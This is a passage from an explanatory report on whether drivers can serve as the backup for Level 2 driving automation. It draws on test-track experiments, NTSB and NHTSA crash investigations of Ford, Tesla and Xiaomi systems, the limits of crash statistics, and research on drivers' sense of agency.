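A series of test-track experiments at Volvo came closer to the motorway trip. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 106 drivers in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for half an hour. All of them worked for Volvo, though not on developing automation. The researchers told them to supervise the car as it followed another at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about 60 metres (roughly three seconds) ahead.

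The first 30 drivers got only vague instructions and no reminders to pay attention. Their car braked for the object by itself, so none of them could crash. Only six steered to avoid it. More than a third had looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch during the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did nothing about the object. Sixteen of them had read a short manual that explained the system's limitations and their responsibility for safety. The remaining 60 had training that included videos and a warning that the system did not detect objects in the road. All 76 got reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained group also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept people watching the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the object.

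For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went through the videos of these drivers frame by frame. In the last two seconds, all but one had their eyes on the road ahead. Those who crashed showed surprise, reached for the wheel and steered later than the others. About a third of them never touched the wheel, around half never steered, and none braked. Having to hold the wheel made no detectable difference. Drivers who had to began steering a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.58 seconds for the trained drivers who didn't.

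Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but expects the car to deal with it. They compare it to two players who each leave a ball for the other. Several drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car, and one had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. By the time such a driver realises that the car won't act, it may be too late for her to act.

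This adds to the laboratory work on complacency, which mostly explains missed failures by where people direct their attention. The drivers here were looking at the object at the end, but their earlier attention still mattered. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, and they may have been out of the loop even while looking at the object.

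Whether drivers crashed was more closely related to their trust in the car than to their training. Of the 76 drivers, 46 reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, including all 21 who crashed. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, and they typically began steering 0.8 seconds earlier than the high-trust group, or about 16 metres at 70 km/h. However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who had just hit something without reacting may have reported high trust because it explained their behaviour. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object, so trust can't be the whole explanation.

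The setting may have encouraged people to do nothing. They were Volvo employees in a Volvo, with a safety driver on board, heading for a balloon or a bag of rubbish. Some said hitting it probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how many motorists would hit a real stopped car. The experiment is much better evidence against the common assumption that a driver who is watching the road and knows the system's limits will act when she needs to.

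Pipkorn's thesis describes a second test-track experiment, in which the car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard became visible. Every driver took over and nobody crashed. They then drove about as well as they had after a period of manual driving, whether the automation had been on for a short time or for up to about 15 minutes. The two experiments differed in more than the request, but the contrast makes sense if the main difficulty is knowing whether the driver or the car should act, because a request makes that clear before the driver sees the hazard.

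### When nothing starts the clock

A silent failure comes without a takeover request, so researchers have to start timing the driver's response from another moment, such as when the hazard becomes visible or the car begins to drift. The result depends on which moment they choose. It also depends on how they treat drivers who don't respond, because those drivers have no takeover time to include in an average.

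Pipkorn and colleagues, like SAE, don't count a known design limitation as a failure, so by their definition the Volvo experiments did not involve a silent failure. The driver's task is much the same whether the automation fails silently or reaches a known limitation.

In studies that compared takeovers with and without a request, Zhang and colleagues found that a request shortened the average takeover time by about 0.6 seconds. That average counts only drivers who eventually acted, so it leaves out the main danger of the automation failing without a request, which is that the driver won't act at all.

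Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people in a modified Level 2 car, first on public roads and then on a test track. Midway through the track session, while some drivers were texting or watching a video, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden behind another car. Several drivers didn't brake for the slow vehicle and left the braking to the cruise control. The researchers had described the steering system accurately to some drivers and made it sound better or worse than it was to others. The descriptions had no effect on how quickly drivers responded, though those led to expect more from the car were more likely to take their hands off the wheel.

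Drivers react more to obvious failures. In *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), 38 people in a Level 3 simulation experienced both a silent fault, in which the turn signals vanished from the car's displays, and a simulated ransomware attack on the screen. They took over more often after the attack. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a missing turn signal gives a driver much less reason to take over than a screen that appears to have been hacked.

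A steering fault may leave the driver even less time to react than a stopped vehicle does. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctioning Level 2 systems, concludes that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognise danger by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. It recommends warning drivers before the car enters a bend. A warning also takes time to understand, and 86% of the accident analysts surveyed for the study expected it to add to the driver's reaction time.

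Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who gets no warning responds to looming, the way an object grows in her view as she approaches it, and compares it with what she expects to see. If she expects the car to brake, she will tolerate more looming before she steps in. They cite an experiment in which adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the vehicle ahead, failed without warning. Its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to slow the car themselves.

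Wang and Zhou's recordings fit this account. The researchers used drivers' own braking after takeovers to model how a person would normally approach the car ahead, then compared the model with what the automation had done beforehand. Drivers were more likely to take over when the automation closed in on the car ahead faster, for the distance left, than the model predicted. But the comparison only slightly improved predictions of takeovers, so drivers must be responding to other things as well.

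One bad experience may not keep a driver alert for long. The 16 Volvo drivers with the short manual had their car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before they reached the rubbish bag. Six did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that trust in a simulated Level 3 car dropped immediately after a failure and then recovered completely. Russell's drivers kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more after their surprise, but the whole experiment took about four hours, so it can't show whether the change lasted longer than that.

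That change in behaviour also makes silent failures hard to study. A driver who has been surprised once is likely to watch for another surprise, so each participant provides only one good measurement. Trust can build quickly. In *Do you trust me?*, most people let the car handle a suddenly revealed hazard after only a couple of hours on public roads. The car avoided the hazard, so waiting did them no harm. Owners may have months of such experiences before the car first fails to avoid a hazard, and no experiment described here lasted long enough to reproduce that.

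## What do real crashes show about drivers as the backup?

The two fatal Ford crashes of 2024 closely resembled the Volvo experiment, but with real vehicles in the lane and no safety driver on board. They happened at night, eight days apart, and killed three people. Both cars were Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column, so the NTSB could reconstruct the system's estimate of where each driver was looking in the last five seconds before each crash.

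### San Antonio: ten seconds to spare

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following the navigation to a charging station. The road was dry, straight and lit, with little traffic. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane, probably with some of its rear lights on. His Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, and neither he nor the car had braked or steered. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

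The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds. He needed about 70 metres to stop with hard braking, so he could have waited almost ten seconds to brake and still stopped in time. A woman ahead of him, in a car with no cruise control, saw the Honda late but avoided it with a quick lane change.

The NTSB lists his last glances in order. At his speed, they correspond to these distances from the Honda:

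| Time before impact | Where he looked | Distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Centre screen | 167 to 120 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 120 to 107 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Centre screen | 107 to 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 53 to 40 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Centre screen | 40 to 7 m |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 7 to 0 m |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. When the first glance ended, he had about one more second to start braking hard and stop short of the Honda. By the second glance he could no longer stop in time, but braking would still have made the crash much less dangerous. The NTSB calculated that a car braking at full force from 146 feet (45 metres) would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. It cites crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

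The car had alerted him to look up 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and he had to look at the road to clear each alert. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and already in his line of sight, so he probably looked towards it and then went back to the screen. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The driver's two 0.4-second glances may have been long enough to see a hazard. The NTSB cites one laboratory study in which people could spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of road footage, when half the clips contained one. But in another, where only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed it 57% of the time. A stopped car on an empty motorway is much rarer than that. The short glances also made it hard to tell that the Honda wasn't moving, because the driver had to notice it growing in his view, which takes time and is hard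 to see from far away.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Ford travelling at 72.4 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra in a roadworks zone on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45 mph. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down ahead of him in the left lane. He was getting out, and the Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra. Both men died. As in San Antonio, neither the Ford's driver nor its systems braked or steered.

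The car recorded this driver as looking through the windscreen for all five seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But the camera's one still picture, taken two seconds before impact, shows the 23-year-old sitting upright with her eyes open, her forearms apparently resting on the wheel and a dark rectangular object that resembles a phone in her left hand. Phone records rule out a call or a text at that moment. The NTSB describes phone use as likely, but it never obtained the phone, so it could not check what else she might have been doing on it.

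She had also been drinking. The NTSB used a hospital blood test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Another test found cannabis, though investigators couldn't tell whether it was still affecting her.

The Philadelphia driver had less time than the San Antonio driver. On the curved road, she could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away. At 71 mph, that would have given her about three seconds before she had to brake hard, close to the average takeover time in experiments. At the speed limit, she would have had more than six and a half seconds. She may have had less than three seconds, because a car ahead of her blocked her view for a period the NTSB could not determine. That car swerved round the stopped vehicles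 shortly before she arrived, and its driver then lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB still concluded that she had adequate opportunity to respond, but this is easier to accept for the San Antonio driver than for her.

The Philadelphia crash is also weaker evidence about automation, because the driver was drunk and doing 72 mph through roadworks at three in the morning. She might well have hit the Elantra in an ordinary car. The automation may have made it easier for her to use a phone, but nobody can know how she would have driven without it. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, and investigators found nothing wrong with his car, the road or the weather.

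### Why the cars did not brake

Both cars had adaptive cruise control and a separate automatic emergency braking system. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention this limit.

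Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it required high confidence of an obstacle from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero out of five. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, far too late for any driver to respond. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle when approaching it at high speed in the dark.

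So the cars probably did what Ford had designed them to do, and the driver was responsible for responding when the system didn't. But even a driver who had read the manual carefully would not have learned that, above 65 mph, the cruise control would not respond to a stopped car. She could easily have learned the opposite from experience, since the same system slows for moving traffic on every trip and can respond to stationary vehicles at lower speeds.

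### What the camera counted as attention

BlueCruise treats a driver as distracted after they look away from the road for five continuous seconds. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds normally restarts the count. In principle, a driver could watch a film for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the trip, without getting an alert.

The San Antonio driver's last glances at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds, less than the two-second maximum that America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommends for in-car devices. The car therefore rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, right up to the crash. But the NTSB worked out that he had been looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That would have exceeded the limit set by Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, which asks for a warning once glances away add up to ten seconds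 in thirty and restarts the count only after a two-second look at the road. Another warning might not have saved anyone, though, since he had already had two.

Investigators of the Philadelphia crash put a stand-in driver in the same model of Ford and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. When he looked at a point just below the windscreen, the system correctly recorded that his eyes were off the road.

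Fixing both faults wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track were looking at the object. A camera can detect when a driver isn't watching the road, but not whether a driver who is watching has understood that she needs to act.

### The causes, and Ford's reply

In each crash, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. In San Antonio, it attributed that failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation and disengagement from driving. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. The Honda's driver was drunk, which may explain that position.

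In Philadelphia, the NTSB attributed the driver's failure to alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone. It traced the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's failure to properly integrate its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise. A driver could use BlueCruise without the speed limiter, or set the limiter to allow 20 mph over the speed limit.

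The NTSB included the monitoring faults in its findings but not in either statement of probable cause. It found the camera system ineffective against distraction and recommended that Ford change it. The only part of Ford's design that it named as a cause in Philadelphia was the handling of speed.

Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that Ford's spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the findings, since a system can work as designed and still be poorly designed. The spokesperson also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents", which is misleading about San Antonio, where the drunk driver was the man in the stopped car. Ford promised to take the recommendations seriously and pointed out that newer versions of BlueCruise work only with emergency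 braking switched on, but neither driver had switched it off. Shepardson, covering the hearing for Reuters, reported the NTSB chair's statement that the crashes would have happened even with the updated BlueCruise.

A longer-running dispute concerns what "distraction" explains. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system, hit a damaged crash barrier at Mountain View, California, while its driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB listed distraction among the causes and ruled out the driver's familiarity with the car as one. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, from CIEHF, a British professional body for human factors specialists, disputes both conclusions. It argues that distraction normally means being diverted from one's main activity, and driving was not this driver's main activity. He knew how to work Autopilot, but in his experience it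 had kept control of the car, which could have led him to trust it too much.

The same objection applies to the San Antonio crash. The NTSB ruled out the driver's experience as a factor because he had bought the car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and understood BlueCruise. But in the same report, the NTSB describes how drivers learn from repeated use that a system can handle a quiet, straight road, and then stop watching. By that account, his experience may have contributed to the crash.

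### Tesla's crashes

Investigators had seen this pattern in Teslas for years. The first fatal Level 2 crash that the NTSB investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and in that time the car had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

NHTSA examined many more cases in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, including those with too little data and those in which another driver was at fault. It classified 211 of the remaining 467 as crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Shepardson reports that Tesla had agreed in December 2023 to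 recall 2 million cars and add safeguards to Autopilot.

These numbers make the San Antonio crash look less like a freak event. But whether an attentive driver had time to react is a judgement about an ideal driver, and the takeover experiments suggest that someone who expects the car to brake will react later than someone who doesn't. The figure of 211 is also a share of crashes, so it doesn't measure how often drivers using Autopilot failed to intervene when needed.

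More recent federal investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also drives on city streets. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reported that NHTSA was investigating 2.88 million cars over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The regulator had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A supervisor has little time to correct that kind of mistake, because the car seems to be driving normally until it fails to slow down.

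Another investigation, into silent failure, began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering an estimated 3.2 million Teslas. By then NHTSA had nine crashes on record, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect when conditions such as glare or fog degrade what its cameras can see, and doesn't warn the driver properly. Tesla has updated the software, but according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. The regulator wants to know whether the system can alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond", as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*.

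In June 2026, NHTSA opened a special investigation after a Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside (ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). The driver told sheriff's deputies that he was using an automated driving system (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). A driver's word is weak evidence of this because he has an obvious reason to blame the car, so investigators need the vehicle's data to check it.

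### A warning that came too late

Unlike the drivers in the Ford crashes, who got no useful warning of the hazard and did nothing, a driver in China was warned and responded but still crashed. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its Level 2 system on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi, the car detected the obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, braking and steering, but the car hit a concrete barrier within a few seconds of the warning, killing three people. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

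At 116 km/h, a car needs about 65 metres to stop under hard braking, plus 32 metres for every second before the braking starts. A driver who brakes as hard as possible after one second therefore needs about 97 metres, which the car would cover in three seconds at its original speed. The average driver in the takeover experiments took almost three seconds to begin responding. The driver in this crash seems to have been faster than most, so paying more attention to the warning would have helped very little. Watching the road might have helped more, if the roadworks were visible from further away than the car could recognise them.

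### Do cars with supervised automation crash less?

All of these cases involve a failure that the driver didn't recover from, because investigators never see the failures that drivers catch. Crash counts alone therefore can't show how often the automation fails or what share of the failures drivers miss. Nine crashes in poor visibility could result from ten failures, of which drivers caught one, or from 9,000, of which they caught all but nine. Drivers would be a poor backup in the first case and an excellent one in the second.

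Wang and Zhou's recordings show that drivers do step in often. Most of those situations would presumably not have led to a crash if the driver had waited, but nobody knows how many would have.

Comparing crash rates avoids this difficulty because it measures only whether the driver and the automation together crash less often than a driver alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made such a comparison in 2024. According to the NTSB, the study compared BMWs and Nissans that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. After allowing for factors such as headlight quality, it found that the cars with Level 2 did not have a lower crash rate. The institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

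An important strength of that comparison is that it accounts for automatic emergency braking, which reduces crashes and comes on nearly every car with Level 2. Anyone who compares Level 2 cars with the average car on the road will credit the steering automation with preventing crashes that the emergency braking prevented.

The study's cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and Level 2 systems have changed a lot since then. The study also looked at whether a car had the system, not whether it was on. If the system were on for a fifth of the crashes owners would otherwise have had, and prevented a quarter of those, their total crashes would fall by only 5%, which a study could easily miss. An increase of the same size would be just as hard to detect. The result is good evidence against a large overall benefit from those systems, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

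Counting only the miles with the system on would seem to solve this, but it creates a worse problem, because people don't use automation on a random selection of roads. Here is an example with made-up figures, in which the automation makes no difference at all to safety:

| | Motorway | City streets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, automated or not | 0.5 | 2.0 | |
| Share of automated miles | 90% | 10% | 0.65 crashes per million miles |
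| Share of manual miles | 30% | 70% | 1.55 crashes per million miles |

The automated miles look more than twice as safe only because most of them are on motorways. Weather and traffic can distort the comparison in the same way, since drivers tend to take over when conditions get difficult. The drivers themselves can also distort it, because people who buy a new car with an expensive driving system may differ from other motorists in age, income and how they drive.

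Manufacturers' own figures are open to these objections. Tesla has repeatedly told investors and customers that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA in June, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. The letter is a political document that relies on Reuters' work, so it doesn't settle how safe the system is. But if a company wants outsiders to believe such a claim, it needs to publish enough data for them to compare similar roads, drivers and cars, and to count the same kinds of crash for the system and for human drivers.

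The federal crash data can't fill the gap. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems could explain the difference in numbers. Teslas automatically send the company data that reveal many of their crashes, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A manufacturer that collects less data will therefore seem to have fewer crashes. Tesla may also be under-reporting crashes in poor visibility, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having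 to recall FSD*.

A study that pools several makes could also find no effect if one design makes its drivers safer and another makes them more dangerous. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving.

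A useful comparison would need the miles driven with each system on, broken down by road type, and a record of takeovers as well as crashes. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers report their automated miles. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026, judging NHTSA's action unacceptable.

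## Does the person at the wheel still feel in control?

Crash records can show whether a driver braked or steered, but not whether she still felt that she was driving. Psychologists call that feeling the sense of agency, and have studied it mostly by having people press keys in laboratories. Some now think that losing it could help explain why drivers fail to step in.

### How to measure a feeling

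The best-known account of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When a person moves, her brain predicts what she will see, hear and feel as a result, and compares the prediction with what happens. She feels that she caused the result if the two match, and the feeling weakens if they don't. For example, a driver who turns the wheel left while the car goes straight knows at once that something else is steering.

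The model explains people's control over their own bodies better than their control over machines, according to a 2019 review by Wen, Kuroki and Asama, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*. In one experiment they describe, people felt some control over another person's movements because they had heard instructions for those movements beforehand. In another, people playing a difficult computer game felt more in control when the software ignored their mistaken commands than when it carried out every command. Achieving the goal seems to have mattered more to them than causing each step, so a driver may still feel in control as long as the car does what she intends.

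The simplest way to measure the feeling of control is to ask people to rate it, say from 1 to 7. But people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently even if they felt the same in each. Asking a driver for a rating also interrupts the driving.

Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency, or the feeling of control. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they are. In the classic procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and presses a key whenever she likes. A tone sounds 250 milliseconds later, and she reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. The experimenters compare her answers with those from trials that had only a key press or only a tone. If she places the press 20 milliseconds later and the tone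 40 milliseconds earlier than in those trials, the perceived gap has shrunk to 190 milliseconds. The effect disappears when the movement is involuntary, which is the main reason for linking it to agency.

Researchers dispute that link. Wen and colleagues report that binding agrees with people's ratings in some studies but not in others, and suggest that it may instead reflect how cause and effect influence the perception of time. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, found that under some conditions binding weakened as people learned when to act, although one might expect them to feel more in control as they improved. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding reflected people's sense of agency when they shared a task with another person but not when they shared it with a computer, which is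 a more specific problem for research on automation.

Binding is also hard to measure in a car. The measurement requires a delay between an action and its result, and a delay in the steering would make the car harder to drive.

### Four settings of an autopilot

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures to test whether automation weakens the sense of agency. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow a planned route. The aircraft had to change heading when another appeared in its path, and the researchers varied how much of this task the computer did.

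| Setting | Choosing the heading | Entering it | Pressing the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Fully automated | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay. After nine trials at each setting, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

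With each step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. In the first three settings, the person always pressed the same button, but the delay seemed longer when the computer had chosen the heading, and longer again when it had also entered it. This suggests that the sense of agency depends on deciding and preparing as well as on the final action. The driver on the motorway trip pressed one button, and the car then chose and carried out every movement for half an hour.

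The fully automated setting is harder to compare with the others because participants didn't press anything, so they estimated the delay from a green light and a sound instead of from their own action. Automation also had no significant effect on their estimates of the shortest delay. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person (−0.84 on average), but this came from only four settings. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly across those settings, even if only one of them reflected agency.

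Berberian and colleagues left it to future research to test whether people who feel more in control also perform better, which matters more for a backup driver than the feeling itself.

### Too weak, or too strong

Wen and colleagues argue that a weak sense of agency is dangerous when the driver still has to supervise the car. People more closely monitor things they control, and feeling in control motivates them to act. A driver who no longer feels in control may therefore stop watching and treat a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3.

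The review's evidence on driving is indirect. In one simulator study, drivers reported less agency than in manual driving even when the car steered only to stop them leaving the road. In another study, people braked later in an emergency when they were using cruise control. The first study measured drivers' sense of agency and the second measured their braking, so neither shows that a weaker sense of agency led to later braking. The review also treats drivers' reduced use of the controls as a sign that they have lost their sense of agency, so it is circular to explain the reduced use by that loss.

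A weak sense of agency might also make drivers feel less responsible. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, another review, describes an experiment in which people who followed coercive orders felt less agency than people who chose freely. A driver who has told her car to drive is more like the people who gave the orders, who also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. The review infers that people who feel less agency must also feel less responsible, but a driver can know she is responsible without feeling in control.

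The opposite danger is that the driver feels in control when she isn't. The players whose mistakes the computer ignored felt in control, which did them no harm because the computer was helping them reach their goal. A driver with her hands on the wheel may feel that she is steering, even though the car would follow the same path without her. Holding the wheel didn't seem to help the drivers on Volvo's test track.

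The effect of steering by hand also depends on the make of car. At the time of the research for *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025), Ford's and Nissan's lane-centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not. A driver who switches between makes could easily think that the car is still helping her steer when it has stopped. Drivers can also take control by accident. "If you flinch, you grab the wheel", one driver told the interviewers for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026).

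Some researchers want to strengthen the driver's feeling of control while the automation keeps control. Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, think it is important to find out how to maintain that feeling, "illusorily" if need be. In a simulation of autonomous driving, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction*, found that participants' implicit sense of agency was strongest when the system explained both its immediate and its longer-term intentions. Explanations could help a driver notice that the car is about to make a mistake. But they don't give her more control, and if they only make her feel better about the car's driving, they could hide that she has stopped supervising it.

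### Does the feeling predict intervention?

The most direct test is a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). Meaningful human control is a standard under which a system must respond to human reasons and its actions must trace back to a person able to answer for them. In the experiment, 24 people drove along a rural road, overtaking slower traffic. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they could steer but not brake. On each of eight automated trips, the car failed to recognise a motorcyclist, gave no warning and steered towards the motorcycle. The driver and the car turned the wheel together on half of these trips, while on the other half the driver got full control by applying more than a slight force to the wheel.

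After each trip, the drivers rated how in control and how responsible they had felt. Those who felt more in control had reacted more slowly to the failure, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster when they shared the steering with the car, which counts against complacency as the explanation. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. The drivers gave their ratings after the event, so the reaction may have produced the feeling.

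The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 relationships between ratings and behaviour and found two that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The other significant result was that drivers felt the car understood them better when its steering conflicted less with theirs. The car followed a fixed path and could not adapt to anyone, so their feeling of being understood was an illusion. How often drivers took over had no detectable relationship with how responsible they felt.

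These drivers also knew the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated trip. The experiment therefore can't show how the sense of agency affects someone whose car has driven well for months.

Surveys include people with more experience of automation, but they record what drivers say they do or would do. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (Titah, 2024), an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research on what leads drivers to retake control of a self-driving car. In the first study, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over. Respondents generally accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control if something went wrong.

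Titah suggests that many users may therefore feel encouraged to avoid the responsibility to intervene, but the result doesn't show that. People could intend to intervene for many reasons other than feeling in control, such as wanting to avoid a crash. Intentions also don't reliably predict what a driver will do when she has three seconds to notice a stopped car.

*The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation* (Tkiouat, 2024), a thesis by one of Titah's collaborators, did find a link between agency and behaviour, but a very weak one. It surveyed 1,665 drivers in Quebec about cars that could at least keep their lane and their distance from other traffic. Those who felt more in control were slightly less likely to use the automation when they were sleepy, tired or unable to focus. A driver one standard deviation above average on sense of agency scored only a tenth of a standard deviation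 lower on this kind of use. Doing other things behind the wheel was linked to it about three times as strongly.

The survey can't show whether feeling in control discourages people from using the automation when they are tired, or whether letting the car drive while they are half asleep weakens the feeling. Drivers who trusted the car more also rated their own awareness of the situation higher, whereas Titah's study linked trust to lower awareness. Tkiouat thinks trusting drivers overestimate how aware they are, which is a good reason not to rely on their ratings alone.

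A weaker sense of agency can even go with earlier intervention. In experiments reported in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), students earned money for each pump of a balloon on a screen, but lost it all if the balloon burst. When they pumped by hand, the balloons that didn't burst had an average of 17.0 pumps. When a computer pumped and they only had to stop it in time, the average was 14.8. In a second experiment, more automation reduced both students' sense of agency and the risks they took. The students had nothing else to do and knew that every balloon could burst, so they had little chance to become complacent. But if the same thing happened in a car, a driver who felt less in control would brake sooner.

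There is slightly better evidence that practising taking control helps. In a simulator experiment for the same thesis, Tkiouat asked 30 people to monitor an automated car from time to time. One group monitored for 30 seconds at a time and then had to take over, while the other monitored for two minutes and didn't have to take over. At a later takeover request, the first group responded in 2.5 seconds on average and the second in 4.2 seconds. The groups differed in both practice and monitoring time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't measure sense of agency.

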